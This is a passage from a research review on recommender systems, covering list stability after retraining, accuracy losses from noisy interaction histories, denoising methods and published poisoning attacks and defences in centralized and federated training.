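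Stability here refers to accuracy, not to how similar the lists are, so the GoodReads results don't show that a recommender with stable lists must be slow to learn.

The need to adapt justifies only some changes. If a user starts listening to opera, the list should change, and if a million other people discover a new singer, it probably should too. Neither case justifies reordering the list because one old interaction is missing from the data. Separate tests can measure stability and response to new tastes, and a recommender could do well on both. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a system that writes summaries of users' listening tastes. It regenerates the summaries after three and seven days in which behaviour barely changes, and treats the result as a measure of stability, not of response to new tastes.

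It is hardest to judge whether a changed list harms users with very short histories. Oh and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that a new user's list should change when one of that user's few interactions does, because each one carries so much information. That reason does not apply when the changed interaction belongs to someone else.

### Evidence from users and live services

There is little direct evidence on whether list changes after retraining affect satisfaction. No published study seems to have given some users stable lists and others equally accurate but unstable ones, and compared their satisfaction. The nearest evidence is about variety, web search and what operators say they want.

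Survey evidence suggests that users prefer lists that change over time. In *Temporal Diversity in Recommender Systems*, Lathia, Hailes and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate lists of ten films over five simulated weeks and collected 104 responses. When the same ten box-office hits appeared every week, the average rating fell from 2.9 stars to 2.3. When about seven of the ten changed each week, but all still came from the 100 biggest hits, ratings stayed near 3.1. Lists of random films never averaged above 2.34. Afterwards, 86% said that recommendations should change over time.

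The list people liked best kept about three films out of ten from week to week, a Jaccard@10 of 0.176. That is close to the LSTM model's 0.168 on Foursquare after random deletions, one of the least stable results in the 2024 study. People evidently do not mind that much turnover in itself, at least when they are rating lists of well-known films. But the respondents saw all five weeks in one sitting and never had to find a film again, so the survey could not measure the main inconvenience Shamir and Lin describe.

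Lathia and colleagues also simulated weekly retraining on Netflix ratings with three older algorithms. Each update added a week of new ratings, yet on average no more than about four of a user's top ten recommendations changed. In the 2024 study, deleting 0.1% of the data replaced five to seven of the deep models' top ten. The models and data differ too much for a strict comparison, but the deep models' lists seem to change more than an ordinary week of new ratings would require.

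Operators want both variety and stability in their recommendations. In *Learning a Personalized Homepage*, Netflix engineers write that they want recommendations to be fresh and respond to what members do, but also stable enough that members know their way around and can find titles they saw recently. An operator can add variety by deliberately rotating some items and keeping those a member seems likely to come back for, but it can't choose which items change when the instability is accidental.

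The best evidence that changed lists can hinder users comes from web search. In *Characterizing Multi-Click Search Behavior and the Risks and Opportunities of Changing Results*, Lee, Teevan and de la Chica (2014) analysed what people did when they clicked a result and then returned to the results page. Changing the list in the meantime could confuse them, so more gave up and the rest took longer to click again. People were less likely to find new content if results changed above their first click, while changes below it were associated with more clicking afterwards. Someone browsing for music is usually not trying to return to a particular result, so changes may do them less harm.

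TikTok's change of US ownership in January 2026 does not show whether changed lists harm users when accuracy stays the same. The new owners announced that they would retrain the recommendation algorithm on US data, according to Social Media Today's *Will TikTok Change Under its New US Ownership?*. Asia Financial's *American Users Ditch TikTok US Over Privacy, Censorship Fears* reports that daily uninstalls then rose by almost 150% over five days, and quotes a user whose feed had switched from niche art and philosophy to sports and winter storms. But users were also worried about privacy and censorship, and a data centre outage was disrupting the app. There is also no sign that accuracy stayed the same or that the retraining had begun.

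A service could get a clearer answer by training two models on the same data with different random seeds and checking that they are equally accurate. It would keep one group of users on the first model and switch another group between the two each week. Accuracy would be the same for both groups, but only the second group's lists would be reshuffled. If users in that group searched more often for items they had already seen, or left the service sooner, the reshuffling would be the likely cause.

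## How noise in many histories affects accuracy

Changing one interaction in a large dataset barely affects next-item accuracy, but removing or falsifying interactions in every user's history can lower it substantially. The size of the drop depends on which interactions change and whether the errors are in the training data or in the input at prediction time.

### Removing items from every training history

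Betello and colleagues removed between one and ten items from the beginning, middle or end of each user's training history. They trained SASRec and GRU4Rec on two sets of MovieLens film ratings and two sets of Foursquare check-ins, from New York and Tokyo. They give exact figures for two model-dataset pairs, with ten items removed and a fixed seed.

| Model and data | Removed from | Recall@20 | MRR@20 | NDCG@20 |
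|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | Beginning | −0.23% | −0.15% | −0.07% |
| | Middle | −0.29% | −1.09% | −0.73% |
| | End | −15.3% | −45.9% | −56.0% |
| GRU4Rec, New York | Beginning | −0.23% | −1.47% | −0.94% |
| | Middle | −0.93% | −0.18% | −0.44% |
| | End | −4.86% | −8.42% | −7.39% |

Only removal from the end had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The other losses are small enough to ignore. In the same paper, changing only the random seed shifted GRU4Rec's MRR by 3.5% on MovieLens-1M and by 4.7% on the Tokyo data.

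The 56% fall in NDCG is hard to reconcile with the other two figures in its row. All three metrics depend on the same ranks, and NDCG falls less than MRR when an item moves down the list. An item that slips from first place to second loses half its reciprocal rank but only 37% of its NDCG. If each metric is a plain average over the same users, with one test item each, then NDCG can fall by at most about 40% when recall falls by 15.3% and MRR by 45.9%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. Any of them would still mean a serious loss of accuracy.

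Removing more items from the end of the histories lowered accuracy further, while removing more from the beginning or middle made little difference. Betello and colleagues write in one passage that accuracy dropped drastically on all four datasets, but in another that the Foursquare data showed no major loss. The 7.39% for New York fits the second description better.

They suggest that Foursquare's longer histories and larger catalogue reduce the effect of noise on accuracy. The median New York user has 173 check-ins, against 96 ratings for the median MovieLens-1M user, so ten items are a smaller share of the user's history. Repetition may also help. People return to the same café, so deleting one visit often leaves others in the data, whereas a user normally rates a film once.

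These results apply to users with long histories. Betello and colleagues left out datasets such as Amazon's product reviews because many users there have too few interactions for ten to be removed.

### Early records and recent ones

Oh and colleagues found that changing the oldest interactions disrupted recommendation lists most, which they call the cascading effect. Betello and colleagues found that the most recent items mattered most for both the lists and accuracy. They attribute the conflict to differences in experimental settings.

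"Early" means different things in the two papers. Oh and colleagues changed interactions that came early in the whole dataset, while Betello and colleagues removed those that came early in each user's history.

The studies also ordered their training data differently. Oh and colleagues trained on mini-batches in time order, so the first updates used the oldest records. Betello and colleagues used RecBole, a software library that shuffles training examples by default, so the oldest records could appear at any point in training.

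Deleting one record removes almost no information about what people like, so its effect has to come from how it disturbs training. But removing ten items from each of 6,040 MovieLens users deletes about 60,000 ratings, enough for the content of the missing records to matter. A person's latest choices are usually the best predictor of the next one.

Finally, the latest items come just before the one the model has to predict. Suppose a user has rated 165 films, the MovieLens-1M average, and the model uses at most the last 50. Deleting the first ten ratings doesn't affect training examples that start after them or the history used for the final test, but deleting the last ten removes the training examples closest in time to the test.

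It may also leave a gap between the history the model reads and the item it must predict. Betello and colleagues always tested on the same final item, but they do not specify whether the model read the full history or the shortened one. If it read the shortened one, it had to predict a choice eleven steps after the last item in its input. Much of the fall in accuracy could then come from out-of-date input, and a model trained on the same incomplete data might do well if given the user's recent history.

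The two findings are therefore compatible. An old record can greatly affect the lists when training runs in time order, even if the model could predict equally well without it. Recent records matter more for accuracy because they reveal more about the user.

### Noise in the history a trained model reads

A mistaken click in a user's history can mislead a model even if it was trained on good data. To test this, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, trained about eight models on the original data and altered only the test histories. At each position, they randomly kept the item, deleted it or inserted another, in the ratio 4:3:3. Users in their Amazon beauty data have 8.7 interactions on average, and the last is the test item, so the model typically has fewer than eight items to read. The noise deletes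 two or three of these and adds about as many false ones.

The researchers added up nine accuracy scores for each model (recall, MRR and NDCG, each at three cutoffs) and measured how far the total fell. SASRec has no special protection against noise. CL4SRec and ICSRec also train on altered or shortened versions of each history, and STEAM learns to correct histories. TCLARec and QCMP-CL are the researchers' own methods from 2025 and 2026.

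| Model | Beauty | Yelp | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | −6.1% | −7.9% | −7.6% |
| CL4SRec | −3.4% | −4.7% | −6.4% |
| ICSRec | −4.9% | −5.5% | −4.9% |
| STEAM | −4.2% | −4.7% | −5.5% |
| TCLARec | −3.2% | −3.9% | −4.3% |
| QCMP-CL | −3.3% | −3.2% | −4.0% |

These losses are surprisingly small for noise that affects 60% of positions. One likely reason is that the models ranked the true item against only 99 random others. Even a damaged history may show that someone buys skincare, which is enough to rank the right cream above most random products but not to pick it out of hundreds of creams.

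Adding the scores together also hides the larger losses. On the Yelp data, SASRec's Recall@20 fell by only 3.8%, from 0.919 to 0.885, while its MRR@5 fell by 11.5%. The true item usually stayed in the top 20 but moved down the list. For a service that shows five suggestions, the loss in accuracy would be larger than the drop in the combined score.

The test also suits the methods that did best, TCLARec and QCMP-CL. Both have a component that learns by undoing random deletions and insertions, the same kinds of error the test introduces. They might do less well on errors with a pattern, such as a child's cartoons in a parent's viewing history.

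*Learnable Sequence Augmenter for Triplet Contrastive Learning in Sequential Recommendation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, used the same test. The 2026 paper repeats the 2025 scores for the models that appear in both, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

### Comparing one noise test with another

Other studies tested random noise in different ways. *Intent-Guided Reasoning for Sequential Recommendation* (Shao and Zhou, 2025) randomly perturbed 20% of interactions. It compared SASRec with ReaRec, which computes several intermediate steps before it predicts, and with the paper's own model, IGR-SR, which also tries to infer the user's broader aims. *AsarRec* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced 10% to 50% of each history with random items. *Disagreement as Signals* gave each training interaction a 10% chance of being replaced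 and left the test items unchanged.

All the scores below are Recall@10, which many of these papers call the hit rate.

| Study | Noise | Model and data | Clean | Noisy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 4:3:3, test histories | SASRec, Beauty | 0.4639 | 0.4373 | −6% |
| | | SASRec, Sports | 0.4597 | 0.4275 | −7% |
| Shao and Zhou | 20% random | SASRec, Toys | 0.0708 | 0.0576 | −19% |
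| | | ReaRec, Toys | 0.0723 | 0.0606 | −16% |
| | | IGR-SR, Toys | 0.0802 | 0.0719 | −10% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 20% replaced | GRU4Rec | 0.0345 | 0.0230 | −33% |
| | | FMLP-Rec | 0.0464 | 0.0293 | −37% |
| *Disagreement as Signals* | 10% replaced, training histories | SASRec, Toys | 0.0340 | 0.0257 | −24% |
| | | SASRec, Office | 0.0431 | 0.0270 | −37% |

The last column is not a reliable way to rank the models. SASRec's losses alone range from 6% to 37%, and the smallest loss comes with the heaviest noise. The results on Amazon's toy data, where 10% noise appears to do more damage than 20%, come from two different datasets. One has 19,412 users and the other 14,117, and SASRec was about twice as accurate on the first before noise was added.

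Where the noise enters also matters, because only false items in the training data can affect predictions for every user. Neither Shao and Zhou nor Zhang and colleagues specify whether they perturbed the histories used for training, those used for prediction, or both. If they perturbed both, their models were trained on false data and then made predictions from more of it.

Some of the scores are also too unstable to support fine comparisons. In the *Disagreement as Signals* experiments, noise raised NDCG@10 from 0.0064 to 0.0112 on toy products for FMLP-Rec, a model that filters the history before predicting, and from 0.0072 to 0.0112 on office products for CL4SRec. These gains of 75% and 56% from random false items probably mean that the clean training runs went badly, although a little noise can sometimes stop a model from memorizing its training data.

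Most of these figures come from papers that introduce a new method, and in each paper the new method comes out best or close to it. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the researchers choose the noise, often with the weakness their method addresses in mind, and know how to get the most out of their own model. Shao and Zhou, for example, tuned several settings of IGR-SR but took the rival models' settings from the original papers. Betello and colleagues were not promoting a new recommender, so their results are a better guide to how ordinary models behave.

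Comparisons are more informative within a single test than across tests. In both Wang and colleagues' test and Shao and Zhou's, SASRec lost more accuracy than every model with some protection against noise, so the protective methods probably help against random errors. How much they would help on a live service is much less clear.

### Training on altered histories

One common reply to noise is to alter the training histories on purpose, so that the model learns to give similar recommendations despite small errors. CL4SRec does this by contrastive learning. In each round of training, it makes two altered copies of a user's history by hiding some items, keeping only a continuous stretch, or shuffling part of the order. It then adjusts the model so that the two copies get similar summary vectors, and copies of different users' histories get dissimilar ones. For two copies $a$ and $b$ of the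 same history, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,b)}}{e^{s(a,b)} + \sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two summary vectors and the sum runs over copies $n$ of other users' histories. The loss is small when $a$ is much closer to $b$ than to anyone else's history. Training adds this loss to the usual one for predicting the next item.

The method assumes that an altered history still shows what the user wants. If someone buys a camera, a lens and a shoulder bag, and the alteration hides the first two, the remaining bag could belong to a commuter. Training still pushes the model to treat the altered and original histories as the same interest. In a history of eight or nine items, hiding even two can easily obscure what the user wants.

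Altering training histories can lower accuracy, and the best type of alteration depends on the data. In Zhang and colleagues' (2025) tests, hiding items slightly raised SASRec's Recall@10 on video games, from 0.0449 to 0.0452, but lowered it on news articles, from 0.0932 to 0.0914. Inserting random items helped on clean video game data, but much less when the histories already contained false items.

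The losses were larger for FMLP-Rec. With no added noise, hiding items cut its Recall@10 from 0.0464 to 0.0438, and a method that trains the model to reconstruct hidden stretches cut it to 0.0241. With 20% noise, both methods again did worse than the unmodified model. Zhang and colleagues point out that FMLP-Rec already has a filter against noise, so further alterations may add confusion and little benefit.

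AsarRec learns which alterations to apply to each user's history. In its developers' tests, it raised FMLP-Rec's Recall@10 to 0.0534 on clean data and 0.0314 with 20% noise, the best result in both cases. But Recall@10 fell 41% from clean to noisy data with AsarRec and 37% without it. AsarRec therefore made the model less robust under a definition that limits how much accuracy may change. A smaller percentage loss can simply reflect lower accuracy on clean data, however, and users would still be better off with AsarRec because it made recommendations more accurate at both noise levels.

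### Removing suspected noise

The other common response is denoising, which tries to find false interactions and delete them or give them less weight. Many denoising methods treat a high training loss as a sign that an interaction may be false. If the model gives an item a probability of 10%, the cross-entropy loss is about 2.3, and if it gives the item 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9. Models tend to give accidental clicks low probabilities, so dropping the interactions with the highest losses should remove many of them.

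Deleting records to which the model gives a low probability also removes sincere but unusual choices. If someone who has played only symphonies plays a heavy metal album, the model gives the album a very low probability, whether they selected it by accident or have become interested in metal. If the method deletes the record, the model doesn't learn about the new interest and keeps giving metal a low probability, so the method may delete the next metal album too. The listener can correct this only by playing a lot more metal.

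Rare tastes are at a disadvantage even without denoising. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *RaSeRec*, argue that frequent patterns dominate training and leave a model poor at recalling uncommon ones. They propose storing past histories with the item that came next, and looking up similar cases when making a prediction. This keeps an unusual pattern available without the model having to memorize it. But the stored histories come from the same training data, so they would include accidental clicks too.

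Correcting histories at prediction time can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues (2025) built a component that can delete suspicious items and insert ones that seem to be missing. When the recommender read the edited histories, its combined accuracy score fell by 4.2% on Beauty, 2.7% on Yelp and 4.3% on Sports. Random deletions and insertions had lowered the same recommender's score by 3.2%, 3.9% and 4.3%, so the corrections did about as much harm as the errors. The researchers attributed this to the recommender not having trained directly on edited histories.

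The component also did little cleaning. In the version that worked best on Beauty, it deleted items at about 1% of positions and inserted new ones at 46%. The method's good results may therefore come mostly from the items it adds to short training histories, even though the paper presents it partly as a way to remove noise.

Another way to spot errors is to have a large language model judge from the titles whether an item fits the rest of a history. *Disagreement as Signals* tested two such denoisers, LLM4DSR and IADSR, and its results are discouraging for this approach on its own. On clean data, both had a lower NDCG@10 than plain SASRec on all three datasets. LLM4DSR is designed for noisy data, but with 10% noise in the office data, its NDCG@10 fell from 0.0187 to 0.0065, while SASRec's fell from 0.0206 to 0.0114.

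A separate check in the same paper helps explain this. The researchers hid one interaction at a time and counted it as harmful if the ranking then improved. They compared these results with a language model's judgments at several points in training. The language model repeatedly flagged harmless interactions and missed harmful ones. How odd a purchase looks is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it helps or harms the prediction of the next one.

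### One plausible item and a few attention heads

A plausible false item is especially difficult for a language model to catch because nothing in its title suggests that it is false. *Disagreement as Signals* showed experimentally that such an item can still sharply change a few attention heads. In a trained SASRec, four of the 16 heads accounted for 59% of the total response to one inserted item, compared with the 25% expected if all heads responded equally. Most of the sensitive heads were in the first of the model's two layers, so their output fed into later calculations.

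Reducing the influence of these four heads at prediction time raised Recall@20 from 4.61% to 4.81%. This small improvement does not show that the sensitive heads are a defect. A recommender has to respond when someone develops a new interest, and the same heads may be what lets it do so. Testing this would require comparing the response to false items with the response to sincere new choices, which the paper does not do.

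The full method in that paper, DC4SR, combines a language model's estimates of which interactions are noise with signals from the recommender's own training, and runs the language model again on cases where the two disagree. DC4SR had the highest NDCG@10 on all three datasets, with and without noise, but 10% noise still cut its NDCG@10 on office products by 34%, from 0.0212 to 0.0140.

### Recommenders built on language models

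There is less evidence about accidental noise in recommenders that are language models. *Reasoning to Rank* tested R2Rank by shuffling the items but added no false ones.

Accuracy losses for language-model recommenders can also be hard to compare with those for ordinary sequential recommenders. Some language-model recommenders only answer yes or no when asked whether a user will like an item. This task is often scored with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item the user liked than to one they disliked.

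If false training examples lowered a model's AUC from 0.70 to 0.63, the AUC would fall by 10%, but the model would lose 35% of its advantage over random guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Random guessing gives a Recall@10 close to zero over a large catalogue, so a 10% fall in recall would remove only about 10% of the model's advantage.

Information about what items are could help recommenders handle noise in some cases. A language model may detect that a lawnmower does not belong among someone's novels, while a model that uses only item IDs has to learn this from other people's purchases. But experiments with LLM4DSR and IADSR suggest that detecting an odd item is not enough to determine whether removing it will improve the recommendations. A fair test would give language-model and ordinary sequential recommenders the same noisy histories, containing both real accidental clicks and random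 items, and rank the true item against the same full catalogue.

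## Attacks meant to make recommendations worse for everyone

Attack experiments give a better idea of how badly a recommender can fail than tests with random noise do, because an attacker can search for the most damaging false data. However, these experiments cover only the attack methods that researchers have tried.

### What an attack model specifies

An attack model describes the attacker's goal, the stage at which they interfere, what they know, what they can change and how much they can change. A reported drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without these details. For example, a 30% drop is more worrying if the attacker needs only a few new accounts than if they need a copy of every user's history.

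In their 2024 survey of poisoning attacks, Wang and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_M}\; L_{\text{attack}}(D, D_M, \Theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{rec}}(D, D_M; \Theta)$$

Here $D$ is the real data and $D_M$ is the false data. In the right-hand part, the service trains its model on both as usual. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the false data so that the trained model $\Theta^*$ scores as high as possible on the attacker's own measure. A seller might measure how often one product appears in people's recommendations, and an untargeted attacker might measure how far accuracy falls.

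Trying every possible set of false data would mean retraining the model each time, so attackers have to approximate. They also rarely have the service's model, so many train a surrogate, their own stand-in model, and rely on the two reacting similarly.

Attacks differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. *AlignPoison* (2026) is a promotion attack on recommenders that generate their suggestions piece by piece. Its attacker can add fake histories, browse the catalogue and see what the service recommends for any history they submit, but can't see the model or any real user's history. Other attacks assume the attacker knows far more.

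### Fake users in central training

In centralized training, the service collects everyone's interactions and trains the model on its own computers. An outsider can usually influence the model only by creating fake users.

SGLD, which Li and colleagues published in 2016, is an early and influential attack of this kind. It targets matrix factorization, which gives every user and item a list of numbers and predicts a rating from the dot product of the two lists. With squared differences, the disruptive half of SGLD maximizes

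$$\sum_{u,i} \left(\hat{r}'_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$ before the attack and $\hat{r}'_{ui}$ is the prediction after it. Fake ratings reach real users because everyone shares the items' numbers.

But if the model predicts three stars for a film that the user would give five, an attack that raises the prediction to 4.5 adds 2.25 to the sum and makes the prediction more accurate. The objective reliably lowers accuracy only if the original predictions were good, because most large changes then move predictions away from the true ratings. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* that SGLD requires the entire rating matrix, which few services publish.

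Infmix, a later untargeted method that Wang and colleagues describe, tries to do more damage with a limited number of fake accounts. It identifies which fake users would influence the model most and prioritizes creating interactions for them.

In a graph recommender, a false interaction can affect users several steps away, because the model treats interactions as links between users and items and combines the numbers representing each user with those of linked items. Social recommenders also use links between people, so the effects of false interactions can spread through those too. But two of the best-known graph attacks in the survey, GraphAttack and GSPAttack, are designed to get chosen items recommended more often, so their results don't measure how much fake users could lower accuracy for everyone.

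In *VENOMREC* (2026), Guan, Hao and colleagues tested a promotion attack on recommenders built on language models. They altered the text and pictures that compromised users post about an item. On average, the item then appeared in the top 20 for 73% of ordinary users, while accuracy stayed at a comparable level. They argue that false interactions alone have limited influence on such models, which rank items largely by their descriptions and pictures. If so, fake clicks might also be a weak way to make their recommendations worse overall, but an experiment on promotion can't establish that.

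### An attack on fairness

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, used fake users to make a recommender less fair. They define unfairness as the difference in average accuracy between two groups, here men and women:

$$\text{unfairness} = \left| \overline{\text{NDCG}}_{\text{men}} - \overline{\text{NDCG}}_{\text{women}} \right|$$

The attacker doesn't know the service's model but has all or part of its training data. A program builds each fake user one item at a time, assigns the account a gender, and periodically retrains a surrogate model to measure whether the gap has grown. It then adjusts its choices to widen the gap.

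The attack on MovieLens-1M used 180 fake users with 160 interactions each, against 6,040 real users. The attack on a sample of LastFM data used 60 fake users with 300 interactions each, against 587 real users. The models were NCF, which applies a neural network to user and item embeddings, and LightGCN, a graph recommender. The figures below are NDCG@50 multiplied by 100.

| Model and data | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
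|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens | 5.25 | 5.61 | 5.16 | 5.43 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens | 6.06 | 5.90 | 5.87 | 5.63 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| NCF, LastFM | 24.64 | 23.67 | 24.44 | 21.46 | 0.20 | 2.21 |
| LightGCN, LastFM | 26.01 | 23.29 | 23.86 | 19.27 | 2.15 | 4.02 |

With NCF on MovieLens, the gap doubled although recommendations improved for both groups. The MovieLens gaps are tiny, and the tables give no variances, so chance could explain some of these changes. The LastFM effects are larger. LightGCN lost 10% of its accuracy for men and 19% for women, which shows that fake users can substantially harm a centrally trained graph recommender. But the attacker needed one fake account for every ten real ones, which would be very hard to achieve on a large service.

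This attack is a borderline case of an untargeted perturbation. It has no target item, and it adds fake users only to change how well the model works. But the attacker wants to widen the gap in recommendation quality between two groups, not to make recommendations worse for everyone, and would succeed if one group's recommendations improved while the other's stayed the same. The attacker doesn't control which group ends up worse off, because the measure ignores the direction of the gap. When Wang and Ge attacked a version of NCF trained to be fair, the gap on MovieLens rose from 0.05 to 0.08, with women getting better recommendations than men.

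### False examples on users' devices

Federated training keeps each user's history on their own device. In every round, the server sends the current item embeddings to a small group of devices. Each device works out how the embeddings should change to fit its user's history, and returns only this update. The server combines the updates and uses the resulting embeddings in the next round.

This arrangement protects privacy, but the server can't check anyone's history for false clicks, and whoever controls a device can send a falsified update. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed how attackers can exploit this with false training examples.

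Their devices train with a loss that compares an item the user chose, $p$, with one the user did not choose, $n$:

$$L = -\log \sigma(z_p - z_n), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is small when the chosen item has the higher score. A malicious device reverses the user's tastes by labeling the items with the highest scores as not chosen and those with the lowest scores as chosen, then computes its update in the normal way. A jazz fan's device, for example, would label the highest-scoring jazz albums as not chosen and nursery rhymes as chosen.

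Extreme examples change the model a lot because the size of each update is proportional to $1 - \sigma(z_p - z_n)$. Once the model scores a user's real choice four points above the alternative, this factor is only 0.018. If the supposed choice scores ten points below the alternative, the factor is almost 1, or about 55 times as large. Update size can't be the whole explanation, because swapping the labels in the first case would give a factor of 0.982, yet label swapping did much less damage in the experiments. Wu and colleagues suggest that the influence of the hardest examples accumulates, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

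They measured Recall@5 on the honest devices, with 1%, 2% or 5% of devices under the attacker's control.

| Model and data | No attack | 1% malicious | 2% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens-1M | 0.0135 | 0.0124 | 0.0116 | 0.0109 |
| NCF, Amazon beauty | 0.0125 | 0.0112 | 0.0107 | 0.0098 |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 0.0550 | 0.0511 | 0.0484 | 0.0459 |

Making 1% of devices malicious reduced the models' accuracy by 7% to 10%, and making 5% malicious reduced it by 17% to 22%. These percentages are based on few correct predictions. Without an attack, NCF put the true next film in the top five for about 82 of the 6,040 MovieLens users, so its 8% loss is about seven users. A fourth set of results, for BERT4Rec on the beauty data, must contain an error, because its NDCG@5 (0.0161) is higher than its Recall@5 (0.0159), which is impossible with one test item per user.

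The attack also did less damage in other researchers' tests. Yu and colleagues found that it reduced recall by 5% to 7% when 1% of devices were malicious. In *UA-FedRec*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022) found that it had almost no effect on news recommenders. They say that FedAttack works only on models that learn a separate embedding for each item ID. A news model instead computes an article's embedding from its title.

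### False updates and robust averaging

In UA-FedRec, malicious devices construct their model updates directly instead of falsifying clicks. They move the embeddings of similar articles apart and those of dissimilar articles together. They also push the part of the model that represents users in the opposite direction from honest devices' updates. Finally, they report more training examples than they have, because the server gives more weight to devices with more examples.

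In MIND, a dataset from Microsoft's news site, the average device has 3.14 examples. Malicious devices that follow the attack's formula claim to have 12, well below the largest honest count of 62. If 1% of devices are malicious, this raises their share of the total weight to nearly 4%.

With 1% of devices malicious, the AUC of NRMS, a news recommendation model, fell from 66.7 to 55.8 on the MIND dataset. Random guessing gives 50, so the model lost about 65% of its advantage over guessing. On a second dataset, from Microsoft's news app, its AUC fell from 65.1 to 59.0. An attacker who knew the titles of only a tenth of the MIND articles still reduced the AUC to 56.0.

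One defence is to combine the updates in a way that outliers can't distort, such as taking the median. If five devices propose changes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the mean is 21.6 and the median is 2. But honest users also differ from one another, and the median discards much of that variation. When Yi and colleagues used the median with no attack, the AUC fell to 56.1, almost as low as under UA-FedRec.

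Gentler defences, norm-bounding and Multi-Krum, kept normal accuracy but gave only partial protection. Norm-bounding shortens any update longer than a set limit. Multi-Krum averages only the updates that most resemble one another.

| NRMS on MIND | AUC, no attack | AUC, UA-FedRec |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted average | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Norm-bounding | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.8 | 60.3 |

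UA-FedRec limits the size of its updates to what is plausible for an honest device, so norm-bounding removes little of their effect.

Rarely used items are a further weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, note that only people who have interacted with an item send useful updates for it. The median is therefore safe for an item only if most of the devices updating that item are honest. Suppose three honest devices propose changes of 1, 2 and 2 for an obscure game, and four malicious devices propose −50. The median is then −50, whereas the same four devices would have almost no effect on a game with a thousand players.

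If the number of users per item follows a power law, $p(x) = Cx^{-\beta}$, then $\tilde{n}$ malicious devices can outvote the honest ones on at least this share of items:

$$1 - \frac{C}{\beta - 1}\,\tilde{n}^{\,1-\beta}$$

In data from the games store Steam, 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of devices were malicious, each item could receive up to 197 malicious updates, enough to outvote the honest devices on nearly all of these items. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks on this principle can stop training from making progress even when defences are in place. (They call the attack Spattack, a name that the promotion attack in *Spattack* also uses.)

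The 97% figure overstates the danger to users. Few people choose rare games next, so an attack could ruin most of the catalogue and still leave many recommendations intact. To reach every item, each malicious device would also have to send changes for the whole catalogue, which would be unusual for someone who plays a dozen games. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider attackers who limit how many items each device changes.

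### ClusterAttack and UNION

ClusterAttack, which Yu and colleagues developed, makes items hard to tell apart. A malicious device sorts the item embeddings into $K$ clusters and sends an update that pulls the items in each cluster toward its centre. If $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the embedding of item $j$ and $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$, the device minimizes

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j \in C_k} \|\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{c}_k\|^2$$

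The effect on recommendations follows from how the model computes scores. For a user vector $\mathbf{u}$ and a dot-product score, the scores of two items cannot differ by more than the distance between their embeddings allows:

$$|\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}_j| \le \|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{v}_j\|$$

For a user vector of (3, 1), items at (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) score 3.0 and 1.8. If both items move nine-tenths of the way to their midpoint, the scores become 2.46 and 2.34. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.12, so a much smaller change elsewhere in training can reverse the order. Items in different clusters can also swap ranks as the clusters form.

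Yu and colleagues tested the attack on two models, matrix factorization (MF) and SASRec, with 1% of devices malicious. Gowalla is a dataset of check-ins. The figures are Recall@5.

| Model and data | No attack | FedAttack | ClusterAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF, MovieLens-1M | 0.0355 | 0.0336 (−5%) | 0.0245 (−31%) |
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.1081 | 0.1001 (−7%) | 0.0655 (−39%) |
| MF, Gowalla | 0.0252 | 0.0237 (−6%) | 0.0166 (−34%) |
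| SASRec, Gowalla | 0.0325 | 0.0305 (−6%) | 0.0222 (−32%) |

The server picked 50 devices at random for each round, so about 60% of rounds should have included no malicious device. The attack still cut the models' accuracy by about a third. Even with only 0.5% of devices malicious, matrix factorization (MF) on MovieLens lost 15%.

The same paper proposes a defence called UNION, which counters the bunching directly. Honest devices also train on a contrastive learning task that tends to spread the item embeddings evenly through the space. The server then applies each update to a copy of the model and calculates the average squared distance between the embeddings of 500 randomly chosen items. If these averages fall into two distinct groups, the server discards the updates in the smaller group.

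The extra task makes this filter possible because it clearly separated the distances produced by honest and malicious updates, which were similar without it. Yu and colleagues combined UNION with existing defences and tested it with MF on MovieLens, where Recall@5 was 0.0355 without an attack.

| Defence | ClusterAttack, 1% malicious | ClusterAttack, 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0245 (−31%) | 0.0195 (−45%) |
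| UNION and Multi-Krum | 0.0338 (−5%) | 0.0329 (−7%) |
| UNION and norm-bounding | 0.0345 (−3%) | 0.0335 (−6%) |

UNION also helped against attacks that don't bunch embeddings together. When 5% of devices were malicious, FedAttack lowered recall by 10% without a defence and by less than 2% with UNION and norm-bounding.

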